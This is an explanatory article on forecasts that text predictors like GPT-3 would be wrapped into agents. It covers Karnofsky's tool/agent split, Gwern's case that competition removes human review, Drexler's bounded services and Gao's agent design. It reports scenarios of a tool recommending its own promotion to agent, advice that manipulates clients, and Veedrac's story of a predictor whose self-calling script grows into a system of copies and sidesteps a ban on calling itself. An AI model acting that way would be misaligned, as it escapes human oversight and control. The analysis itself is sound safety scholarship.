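# Forecasts that users and markets would wrap language models into agents

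## Text predictors, tools and agents: the background

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it estimates what is likely to come next. Between 2020 and 2022, when such models had just become good enough to write passable essays, a number of writers forecast that users and companies would turn them into agents. To do this, they would put ordinary software around a model, give it a goal, let it keep notes and issue commands, and run it repeatedly until it reached the goal. The main reason given was economic. A system that does a job is worth more to most people than one that advises them on how to do it.

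The forecast joins a model that appeared in 2020 to an argument about tools and agents that was by then eight years old.

### GPT-3 in mid-2020

The model was OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it as a neural network with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer one or a punctuation mark.

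Training had one objective, next-token prediction. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token which really did follow gets a higher probability. In symbols, the model breaks the probability of a text x₁, …, xₙ into a chain of single predictions,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

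and training minimises the average of −log P over the tokens in the data. Nothing in this formula concerns whether a text is true or useful, or what happens after somebody reads it. Brown and colleagues themselves listed as a limitation that the objective weights every token equally, with no notion of which ones matter.

A model of this kind produces text one token at a time. The network returns probabilities for the next token, a small piece of software uses them to pick a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. So even the simplest use of GPT-3 already involved a loop, run by software outside the network, that fed the model's output back in as input. The forecast was that users and markets would build more into this loop.

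The prompt is the text that the user supplies at the start. GPT-3 had no separate channel for instructions, so users steered it by writing an opening whose likely continuation was what they wanted. Changing the prompt could improve its results without changing its parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in the prompt, it scored 86.4%.

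GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words. This limit, called the context window, covered both the prompt and the answer, and text outside it had no influence on the next token. Brown and colleagues could typically fit between 10 and 100 worked examples in the window.

GPT-3 also retained nothing from one call to the next. Running it did not change its parameters, so every call started from the same state. If a user gave her name in one call and asked for it in the next, she would get a guess, unless she or her software had saved the first exchange outside the model and pasted it into the second prompt.

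The last restriction, that the model returned text and did nothing else, matters most for the forecast. OpenAI (2020), announcing the commercial service through which outsiders could use GPT-3, described it as a "text in, text out" interface. A prompt asking for an email to a landlord would return the text of an email, perhaps followed by the words "Email sent", but no email would be sent. Developers of later systems still have to check whether the actions a model reports actually happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight has been booked, where success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

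Brown and colleagues expected prediction alone to reach its limits. They wrote that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions". One remedy they suggested was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts the model towards those that earn reward. The forecast also allowed for a cheaper remedy, which is to change the software around the model and leave the model itself alone.

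### Karnofsky's tools and agents

The terms for this change, "tool" and "agent", came from Holden Karnofsky's (2012) *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. In it he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend a small non-profit devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent, when he thought it could just as well be a tool.

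His example was Google Maps. The program scores many routes on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. However good the scoring gets, the program only suggests a route, and a person still has to drive the car.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short instruction sets. In both, the first instruction is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool's second instruction is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and which other actions also score well. The agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A". He observed that in most or all modern software, programmers can separate the two steps and so choose which second step to install. IBM's question-answering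 system Watson acted as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally well list its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

Karnofsky concluded from this that tool mode ought to be the default picture of advanced AI and would be far safer. But if the two designs share their first and harder step, then anyone who has a good tool can turn it into an agent with one short instruction. His essay describes how the change might happen. He allowed a tool a fixed set of simple, safe actions for gathering data, such as Google queries, and added that its operators could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. Each omission is sensible on its own, but enough of them would leave a system that acts without anyone checking it.

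The dispute that followed was mostly about whether a tool would be safe. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky reclassified Karnofsky's tool as a kind of planning "Oracle", a type of question-answering AI that the institute already worried about. The forecasts of 2020 to 2022 concern a different question, whether people would keep it a tool.

Karnofsky's essay appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012, although *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, dates it to May 2013. The post includes an update from September 2012, and Karnofsky (2016) calls it "my 2012 post".

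GPT-3 fits the scheme only in part. It had no parameter P and scored no actions, so it lacked the visible scores and ranked alternatives that made Karnofsky's tool reassuring. When asked for a plan, it produced the sort of plan that tends to follow such a request in written text, which might be good or nonsense. The second step was still separable, however. GPT-3 displayed its text and a person decided what to do about it, but nothing in the model prevented a programmer from sending the text somewhere other than a screen.

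### What a wrapper is

A wrapper is ordinary software around a model that gives it a goal, stores its notes, carries out its commands and calls it again. Engineers more often say "scaffold" or "harness". Anthropic uses those two words interchangeably for the system that enables a model to act as an agent. By that definition, a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead uses the words for two different parts of a wrapper. The scaffolding is the standing instructions, tool descriptions and required output format, while the harness is the loop that calls the model, handles its requests and determines when to stop.

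Daily Dose of DS's *The anatomy of an agent harness* repeats an analogy from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which compares a bare language model to a processor with no working memory, disk or connection to the outside. Few people would call a processor alone a computer, although it is the hardest part to make. In the analogy, the context window serves as the working memory, an external database as the disk, and the code that connects the model to other programs as the device drivers.

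Three cases show where the definition bites.

A simple chatbot is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, even though it has some software around it. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a program must paste the whole conversation back into the prompt at every turn, which gives the chatbot a simple form of memory. But each call is still triggered by a person's message, and no software executes the output. The user reads it and decides what to do.

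Suppose the model can now run one web search. It writes a query, the software sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. Because the software has carried out a command, a strict reader might call the system an agent. Karnofsky would not have, because he allowed tools to take simple actions such as querying a search engine. Anthropic calls a model with search, tools and memory attached an "augmented LLM" (LLM stands for large language model), and the programmer Simon Willison remarked that using "agent" for this alone never felt right to him. An agent, as the word is used here, carries out a series of actions and uses the result of each to choose the next. A system that runs only one search is therefore a tool, though it already has most of the parts of an agent. It would count as an agent if it could run a second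 search that depended on the first, or if the search engine were replaced with an email account.

The third program calls the model repeatedly. It passes each of the model's commands to the outside world, feeds the result back, and stops when it reaches its goal or a limit on the number of rounds. This program is an agent in the full sense, and it fits the definition that Willison (2025) settled on after years of avoiding the word. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* gives it as: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A loop alone is not enough, because a program that has a model redraft a letter twenty times and then shows the user the result is only giving more polished advice.

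A loop that asks a person to approve every command is common but hard to classify. It is an agent by Willison's test but closer to a tool by Karnofsky's, because a person still decides whether each planned action is carried out. OpenAI's definition, which Willison recorded in October 2025 and thought much too vague, emphasizes independence by describing an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". In practice, how independently the loop works depends largely on how closely the person reads each command before approving it.

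### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast is really a bundle, and its parts can come true or fail separately.

1. A next-token predictor can be run as an agent.
2. Agency pays.
3. Someone will build such agents whatever the risks.
4. They will work well enough to matter.

Hobbyists might build agents that make no money, and governments might forbid agents that would have been profitable. The first claim could be true even if wrapped models took actions and pursued goals very badly. The only strict dependence between the claims is that the fourth cannot be true of wrapped predictors unless the first is.

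The first claim is about engineering, and designs such as the one Leo Gao published in 2020 were attempts to show that nothing essential was missing. GPT-3 gave some grounds for doubt. Brown and colleagues reported that its longer texts began to lose coherence and sometimes contradicted themselves, which is a weakness in a system that must stick to a plan. The claim would fail if competent programmers built the loop, the memory and the connections, and the model still could not choose a sensible next step based on the result of the last one. It would also fail, less obviously, if wrapped models became useful only after heavy further training on acting. The successful systems would then no longer be mere predictors, and the forecast would have been right that agents would arrive but wrong, or at least incomplete, about where they would come from.

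The second claim compares two ways of doing the same task. The popularity of chatbots that only advise does not refute it, because people may use them for things that need no action. Gwern's essay attaches a condition to the claim, that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". The claim would fail if customers who could have either kept choosing advice, or if checking an agent's work and fixing its mistakes regularly took more labour than the agent saved. Running costs also matter, since a loop calls the model many times. Brown and colleagues conceded that models of GPT-3's size were expensive and inconvenient to run, but estimated that generating 100 pages took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of energy.

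On the third claim, Karnofsky had already heard the argument that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. He did not deny that this might happen, but replied that such a programmer would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the proper answer was security measures to stop the launch of unsafe agents. In 2020 such measures looked feasible for GPT-3, because OpenAI kept the model on its own servers. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asked how open-ended it was, could cut off access, and named "a human in the loop" among the constraints that make an application safer. The claim would be false if such controls, laws or a shared norm among developers kept developers from turning capable models into agents for years, even though they knew how to do it and could profit from it. A lone enthusiast with a weak model would technically satisfy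 the claim, so a better test is whether the leading companies build agents from their best models despite seeing the danger. People who build agents because they think them harmless provide little evidence about restraint.

The fourth claim is the vaguest, because "matter" has no natural threshold and, without a deadline, supporters can always say the forecast needs more time. A fair standard is whether agents finish tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, reliably enough that people hand over such work without following every step. Brown and colleagues imagined a bot that would fall short of this standard. It would spread disinformation on social media with posts that made sense 99% of the time. This would save labour, but a person would still have to filter out the remaining 1%, which would limit how far the operation could grow. The fourth claim would have failed if, by late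 2026, wrapped models could manage only short tasks or needed a supervisor for nearly everything, even if agents were widely sold.

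## Why agents were expected to outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in 2016, four years before GPT-3, and later revised, is the fullest defence of the claim that agency gives AI systems an advantage. The essay responds to Karnofsky's case for building advanced AI as a tool. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises Yudkowsky's earlier objection to that case, which was that such a tool would be hard to build and was not obviously what the field would produce. Gwern supposed that someone had built a good one and asked whether it could compete with systems that act.

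In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. Agents give buyers more of what they want, and they also become better at prediction, which was supposed to be the tools' speciality. The "want" in the title is figurative. The pressure he describes comes from the people who choose between programs, so the programs themselves need not desire anything.

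### Outcomes, advice and the person in the loop

The economic half of the essay begins with what buyers want. Someone who asks for directions usually wants to get to the destination, and would rather not drive at all. Even excellent advice about which share to buy for the next few microseconds is of little use to an investor, because the chance is gone before she can read it. Gwern treats the scores researchers use to rank tools, such as accuracy on a standard set of photographs, as proxies for results that people want outside the program.

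Gwern expects competition to spread agents once some buyers choose them, even though plenty of people would rather decide for themselves. In trading or war, a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, which gives even people who prefer tools a reason to switch. One of his examples is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to weigh the later effects of each recommendation. A lead researcher on the project called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. But the company chose the new system, and an improvement by YouTube's measures is not necessarily one that viewers would have chosen.

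The next premise concerns speed, and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. Suppose the AI's share of the working time is p and the AI becomes s times faster. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p), because the untouched part still takes as long as it did before.

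Take a task that lasts 60 minutes, of which the AI works for 48 and a person reviews the result for 12.

| Arrangement | AI's work (minutes) | Human review (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| AI ten times faster | 4.8 | 12 | 16.8 |
| AI infinitely fast | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| AI ten times faster, no review | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

A company that keeps the reviewer can never get below 12 minutes per task, however much it spends on better AI. A rival whose AI is only ten times faster than the original can get to 4.8 minutes by dropping the review. The temptation to drop it also grows as the AI improves. Doing so would have saved 20% of the time with the original system, and it saves 71% with the faster one. Running more copies of the AI does not help much, because one reviewer working an eight-hour day can clear only 40 tasks.

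In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. He adds that the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm that faulty software nearly ruined in 2012, should not have surprised anyone. High-frequency trading firms could not stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when something went wrong, it was hard for anyone to diagnose the problem and intervene before the losses mounted.

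Amdahl's law does not cover whether a human reviewer improves the results. Gwern argues that the human contribution shrinks as the AI improves and may eventually turn negative. His strongest example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, he writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He makes a similar point about airline pilots, because human error now causes most accidents. This evidence is weaker, since accident counts leave out the flights that pilots saved.

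### When review is worth keeping

Chess has clear rules, and a lost game costs little. Elsewhere a slow reviewer may be a bargain. Let q be the chance that the AI's output contains a serious error, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss it would otherwise cause, and R the cost of the review, including the delay. Review is worth keeping when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

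q × c × L > R.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 12 minutes cost $15, the AI makes a serious error once in 100 tasks, and the reviewer catches four in five of those errors. Review then saves money on average if an error costs more than $1,875. It would be worthwhile for large payments but not for most routine emails. If the AI's serious error rate fell to one in 10,000 tasks, the threshold would rise to $187,500.

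So better AI weakens the case for review on any given task. But people hand riskier work to systems they trust, which raises L, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger. The reviewer's hit rate, c, may also fall. Gwern expects people to check less as their trust grows and to lose the skill of checking, like drivers who follow their navigation system without looking at the road. He also notes that the people OpenAI paid to rate its models' answers were easily fooled by ones that were fluent but wrong. If c falls far enough, the company is paying for reviews that catch few errors.

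Companies can also keep some of the benefit of human review without delaying every task. If software can pick out the riskiest tenth of tasks and send only those to the reviewer, the average in the example is 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 minutes, close to the speed of the system with no review. This system is still mostly an agent, since nine in ten tasks go through unchecked, but it shows that a person can be part of a process without slowing it down severely.

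Gwern allows that the inequality can favour tools. He writes that legal regulation, fear of rare but very bad outcomes, and worry about many systems failing together (hackers might seize a whole fleet of drones) "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs". The law matters because a company weighs its own losses. If a mistake mainly harms strangers, the company's L is too small and it will drop the review too early, unless a court or a regulator makes it pay. The economic half of the argument therefore predicts a steady pressure towards agents, stronger in some trades than in others, but not the disappearance of every tool.

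### Can acting make a system a better predictor?

In the second half of his essay, Gwern argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. Every predictor depends on choices about what to learn from, how long to compute and what to remember. Gwern argues that a system that learns to make these choices well for itself will end up predicting better than one for which people fixed them in advance.

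The argument about data is the easiest to make exact. In a simple case, points on a line from 0 to 1 are "safe" below an unknown threshold and "unsafe" above it, and a learner must locate the threshold to within ε. A passive learner receives labelled points at random and needs on the order of 1/ε of them, because most land far from the threshold and add nothing. An active learner asks for the label at the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) labels. For a precision of one part in a thousand, that is 10 labels instead of roughly 1,000. The active learner gains because the most useful next example depends on what it already knows, which is also true in real problems, though they are rarely this tidy.

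Sometimes no fixed dataset is enough. Gwern imagines training a robot arm to grip objects from a record of random movements. A successful grip needs a long, finely adjusted sequence, so the record would probably contain no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess, observes the result and tries again can get closer to a successful grip. Records of expert behaviour also have gaps. Programs trained only on human games of Go can have serious trouble answering certain hopeless strategies, which are missing from the records because good players never use them. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, first reached about professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then surpassed all humans by playing against itself.

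Computation and memory follow the same pattern. A network that can control how long it processes an input will take longer on hard cases and finish easy ones early. One with an external memory can store an intermediate result and look it up later. Gwern also includes attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and methods that let software choose a network's learning rate or even its design.

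This evidence is uneven. Attention is a choice in some sense, but GPT-3 uses attention throughout and still only turns text into text. If picking out the relevant words in a sentence makes a system an agent, then Karnofsky's tools were already agents and the dispute is only about what the word "agent" means. The case is much stronger where the choices reach outside the program, to ask for new data or try something and see what happens. Gwern acknowledges that such systems are harder to build, can take far more computation to train and may need either more data or less. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but thinks it is the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

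He also offers a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can give answers, which is all a tool can do, and can also take other actions. Every strategy open to a tool is therefore open to an agent, so the agent's best strategy is at least as good as the tool's, and better when other actions help.

Gwern calls the proof trivial and attaches two conditions to it. The agent needs enough data to learn not to act where acting doesn't help, and a long enough time horizon for the benefits of acting elsewhere to outweigh what it loses by exploring. Both conditions concern whether training finds the best available strategy. An agent has more options to search than a tool, which takes longer, and it can do worse than a tool if it hasn't learnt when not to act. The proof also compares only performance. It leaves out the usual reasons for preferring a tool, which are the cost of running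 an agent and the damage it might do while achieving a good score. Gwern also grants that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

### Trained agents and wrapped predictors

The agents that Gwern expected to replace tools were systems trained to act by reinforcement learning, such as AlphaGo and programs that learnt to play Atari games from the score. His essay did not forecast that programmers would wrap a finished text predictor to make an agent, as they later did with GPT-3. It mentions GPT-3 only in a later aside, where he writes that the danger of planning inside a supposed tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents through prediction alone.

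The economic argument applies to wrapped predictors almost unchanged, since a buyer who wants a result does not care how the supplier trained the system. The intelligence argument applies only in part. A wrapper can let a model choose which documents to read, how many times to run and what to write in its notes, which gives it some of the advantages in computation and memory. But even in a wrapper, GPT-3 cannot choose its training data, because its training is over. The superset proof is also weaker for a wrapped model, which can in principle decline to act but cannot learn from experience when to decline, because its parameters no longer change. The essay gives good reason to expect demand for agents, but much less reason to expect that a predictor in a loop would be a good agent without later training by reinforcement learning.

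### A tool that recommends its own promotion

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines giving a tool a goal and asking for the best plan to achieve it with the user's resources, such as money, energy and influence. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else available. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore likely to include turning the tool into an agent with that goal, and that the smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

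Armstrong called this a "somewhat weaker argument" than an earlier one of his on a related theme. In the discussion, a critic objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would do just that. Armstrong answered that, before stopping, the tool may still have suggested a plan that makes it an agent. When another reader asked where the line between tool and agent lies, Armstrong replied that the concepts are clear at the extremes and muddled in the middle, and that the real question was how far his toy example generalises to actual systems.

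The market argument applies to any useful program, however simple, because the pressure to turn it into an agent comes from its users. Armstrong's argument requires a system that searches through plans, scores them by their results and considers changing itself as a way to get those results. GPT-3 did none of these things. A designer could try to address Armstrong's worry by excluding plans that alter the system, but that would not stop customers from preferring a competitor's agent.

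K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, offered a partial technical answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He distinguished two ways of optimising advice. If developers optimise it for the results it brings about, a system can score better by manipulating the client into following it. If they optimise it for the results it would have if followed, the chance that the client follows it doesn't affect the score, so a tool gains nothing by manipulating the client or disguising its plan. The best plan could still be the one Armstrong feared, and the client would then have to recognise and refuse it. Drexler also warned that competition could undo the remedy, since the advice that sells best is often the most appealing and may be harmful.

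### Bounded services in place of open-ended agents

Drexler's larger objection to the case for agents is that nobody needs them in order to get the benefits. People value AI for particular services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service calls for every ability at once. If customers keep wanting new services, what they need is a good way of developing new services, and that is a task AI can also help with. The result would be a large collection of systems, each with a limited job, which together could do anything a general agent could. One of Drexler's chapter titles states the conclusion: "AGI agents offer no compelling value". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do any intellectual task that people can.)

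The arrangement would also let developers test components separately, set several systems to propose competing designs, and have others look for faults in them. Drexler also disputed that human oversight must slow the work. He distinguished participation, in which a person acts inside the process and may delay it, from guidance, in which a person sets its objectives, and monitoring, in which a person watches for problems. Guidance and monitoring can happen while the work continues. In the 60-minute example, a person who monitors the AI as it proceeds adds no time, although she may notice a bad action only after it has happened. Drexler applied this argument to basic AI research, and said that applications with direct effects on the world raise different problems.

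He partly conceded the argument about speed. He expected competition to favour direct control by AI in what he called tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. For strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is more time, he thought people could keep their authority while giving up little, because a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even when a nuclear strategy provides for an immediate response, officials plan and revise it over decades. This is another form of the review inequality, in which L is large and delay does almost no harm.

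This defeats less of Gwern's case than the chapter title suggests, because he and Drexler were arguing about different things. Drexler argued against a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, and his services explicitly include agents with bounded tasks. A wrapped model that books flights is both an agent and one of his services. The market could therefore reject the open-ended agent and still adopt many bounded ones. Bounded services also fail to satisfy at least one customer, the person who wants a machine to make money by whatever means it finds. Drexler listed money-maximisers among the open-ended agents that people might well build, and thought AGI likely to arrive "unless actively prevented".

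Drexler had also argued that combining every ability in one system would only add complexity, but a single language model turned out to be able to translate, summarise and write code. In 2023 he acknowledged that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought. He still saw the world at that time as one of AI services.

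### Keeping the predictor apart

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, objected in 2023 only to the half of the argument about intelligence. He accepted that agents would be useful and that people would build them, and he did not insist on keeping a human in the loop. He claimed that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. A model becomes intelligent by absorbing enormous amounts of computation, and predicting a fixed body of text is a very efficient way to do that. Barak pointed out that nobody could take 3.6 trillion training steps by having a model act and then wait for a reward, because that many consecutive actions at one second each would take more than 100,000 years.

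Barak compared the predictor to a forklift. In a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, he argued, the predictor would do about 99.9% of the computation, and a small amount of further training and prompting would turn it into an agent. This account fits the later wrappers better than Gwern's essay does, but it doesn't refute the economic half of Gwern's argument. The usual reply to Barak was that if a predictor is so easy to turn into an agent, people will soon do it when there is money to be made.

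The 99.9% figure measures what went into the system, and a small final stage can greatly affect what comes out. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from a fixed set of games, as Barak recommends, but it became superhuman by acting. Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can play millions of games against itself and score each one immediately. Barak's point about waiting for rewards is stronger where each trial takes a day or a mistake could lose a customer.

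Where Barak described a division of labour, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed to enforce one. Their *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. To keep it from becoming an agent, they suggest among other things a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with current assistants. Developers train those to please, which in LawZero's view teaches them to care about the effects of what they write. (LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea.)

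Bengio and colleagues hope that developers and policymakers will invest in this safer path, but that hope does little to answer the market argument. Gwern argued that users will pay for action, and a Scientist AI that only explains leaves someone else to act. It might still win customers in research, where an explanation is often the product. A drug company, for example, has to run clinical trials whatever its software recommends. But a travel agency needs flights booked and would have little use for a theory of flight prices.

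The proposal has a more promising commercial use as a guardrail on another company's agent, "regardless of how it was built", as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) puts it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the patch is installed, the predictor estimates its likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. This use answers one part of Gwern's argument. If the check took 30 seconds instead of 12 minutes, the task in the earlier example would take 5.3 minutes, and a cautious company could keep both the agent and the check while losing very little speed.

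*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would use an untrusted agent if its guardrail must be equally intelligent, as Bengio and colleagues accept, and costs about as much to run. One natural reason is that only the agent can act, but anyone who owns a trustworthy predictor of equal intelligence can put a wrapper around it, just as with Karnofsky's tool, and sell the result as a safer agent. LawZero describes larger agentic systems built on top of its predictor as the direction of its current research. Its formal safety case covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but does not cover these larger systems.

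## How a loop, memory and actions turn a predictor into an agent

In *Building AGI Using Language Models*, posted on 9 August 2020, the AI researcher Leo Gao described a way to turn a text predictor into an agent. He acknowledged that GPT-3 had no memory of past exchanges and could not follow a goal, so he proposed that software around the model handle both. The model itself would answer questions about what happens next in the world, which he expected larger models to do well.

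### Gao's tree of imagined actions

Gao expected this because a text predictor runs out of easy improvements. Once a model has learned which words tend to follow which, and then grammar, it can reduce its errors further only by getting subtler things right, such as not contradicting itself. A model that expects a dropped glass to break will predict the next sentence of a story better than one that doesn't. The average error can't fall below the Shannon entropy of the text, which is the randomness that no predictor could remove. Gao argued that nobody could tell the writing of a model at this limit from a person's, and that GPT-3 was evidence that larger models would keep moving towards it. He admitted that nobody knew how close a model had to get before its predictions were good enough to act on.

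To turn such a model into an agent, Gao gave it a goal, getting as many paperclips as possible. The obvious approach is to ask the model which action would produce the most paperclips. He thought this would probably fail, because the model could not consider everything that might follow well enough to give a reasonable answer. His design breaks the decision into smaller questions:

1. The software describes the current situation and has the model continue a list of things the agent could do.
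2. It picks an option, asks the model what would happen next, adds the predicted result to the description, and repeats this until it has an imagined sequence of several actions.
3. It asks how many paperclips the agent would have at the end. In Gao's example, the agent sorts eBay's paperclips by price and spends $100 on the first item.
4. After many such sequences, it compares the options by their average results and chooses the best.

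This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for playing Go use to look ahead. If N imagined sequences begin with action a and end with r₁, …, r_N paperclips, the estimated value of the action is

Q(a) = (r₁ + … + r_N) / N,

and the agent takes the action with the largest Q. Suppose that three sequences beginning with an eBay search end with 5,000 paperclips, 4,000 and none (the seller never ships), while three that begin with bending wire by hand end with 200, 250 and 300. The averages are 3,000 and 250, so the agent goes to eBay.

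Gao's agent has to rely on the model's predictions of what each action will do, whereas in Go the rules fix the result of every move. The errors add up. If the model predicts each result correctly nine times in ten, a four-step sequence is right throughout about 66% of the time and a ten-step sequence about 35%. The search can even make matters worse, because the option with the highest estimate may be the one that the model has most overestimated. A single decision can also take 900 calls to the model, if the agent searches a hundred sequences of four steps and uses two calls per step, one for the options and one for the result, plus a final call per sequence for the total.

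The chosen action will often be vague, such as finding the cheapest way to buy paperclips, so the software has the model split it into smaller goals, such as finding the cheapest paperclips on Amazon. The model then translates its words into code, shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) or key presses, and the software runs them. The results return to the model as text. If a result is not text, such as a screenshot, another program first describes it in words.

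The agent's memory is a written account of its situation. The software prompts the model to add a summary of the important parts of each observation, and periodically to delete what it no longer needs. Otherwise, the notes from a long task would outgrow GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. But the model might delete something that matters later, such as a note that it has already paid for an order.

Gao called the design a thought experiment and said that GPT-3 could not model the world well enough to make it work. He said his biggest assumption, and the one most likely to be wrong, was that larger models would be much better at this. If asking the model did not produce usable answers, he suggested fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples). Despite these doubts, he thought the design deserved attention as a warning, because it gave a concrete path to a rough form of AGI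 with some real chance of success. A commenter on LessWrong replied with an old joke about how practice differs from theory.

### A model that keeps its own notes

*From GPT to AGI*, a short forum post labelled "shower thoughts" by its writer, concentrates on memory and does not use tree search. The idea came from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Players could pin a passage that the game then included in every prompt, which kept the model pursuing the goals in it. The post proposes letting GPT-3 edit the pinned text. OpenAI had already shown the model turning plain English into console commands, so it could write a command to save a note, which the software would add to later prompts. Another command would let it search Google. The post suggests that people would mentor the agent at first, and that it could research and write newspaper articles or take part in cyberwar.

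This simpler design already has a loop, memory and actions, because the notes from one call can influence later ones.

The writer hoped that larger models would have room for many more notes. A reply pointed out that the obstacle was the computing resources needed for a long window, which depend less on the number of parameters than on the window's length. The attention mechanism compares every token in the window with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of that length. A window of 30,000 tokens is about 15 times longer than one of 2,048 but requires about 215 times as many comparisons. According to the reply, even a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, could need 300 gigabytes of memory for a 30,000-token window.

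A guide to AI Dungeon added that pinned text takes up space in a fixed-size window, so every note pushes out part of the story. Its author also doubted that the model could choose good notes without close supervision, since it tended to get stuck on a phrase and repeat it. Saving notes to a file therefore solves only part of the memory problem, because the model can use only the notes that fit in the window, and something has to choose which ones to load.

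### A predictor that answers with a program

Gao and the forum writer set out to design an agent, but the main character of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story with commentary by a writer who goes by Veedrac, is trying to avoid making one. He or she has built a very capable text predictor and thinks it is harmless because it has no desires, keeps no memories between calls and can manage only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time.

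The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short shell script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas. For each idea, it calls the model again for code to carry it out, then runs whatever code comes back.

The script would not have worked as written. It calls the model through a program whose name the model made up, because the prompt didn't give the real one. It also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the request for code would not include the idea. Veedrac comments on the invented name and acknowledges that code of this kind might crash.

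In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have failed, or placed a lot of paperclip orders. In the most extreme case, one call produces code that gives later calls the time remaining, other code starts a database of results, and the programs grow into a coordinated system that shuts down its less organised copies. The underlying model gets no smarter, because all the growth happens in the software around it.

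Veedrac argues that none of this requires the model to want anything. Training had made it good at answering, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question. On this view, the danger comes from the ability to find very effective answers, and an agent is just a convenient way to carry them out. "The agent doesn't have to be the smart piece of the system," Veedrac wrote, and a few badly made scripts would be enough. Forbidding one design would not help much. When the user in the story tells the model that it may not call itself, it recommends using another model instead.

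Veedrac's argument fills a gap in Armstrong's argument about tools that recommend their own promotion. Armstrong assumed a system that searches through plans and considers changing itself, while Veedrac assumes only a predictor that can write what a skilled programmer might suggest and a user who runs the code. A commenter half-jokingly suggested that someone could well build a tool to run such code at the press of a button.

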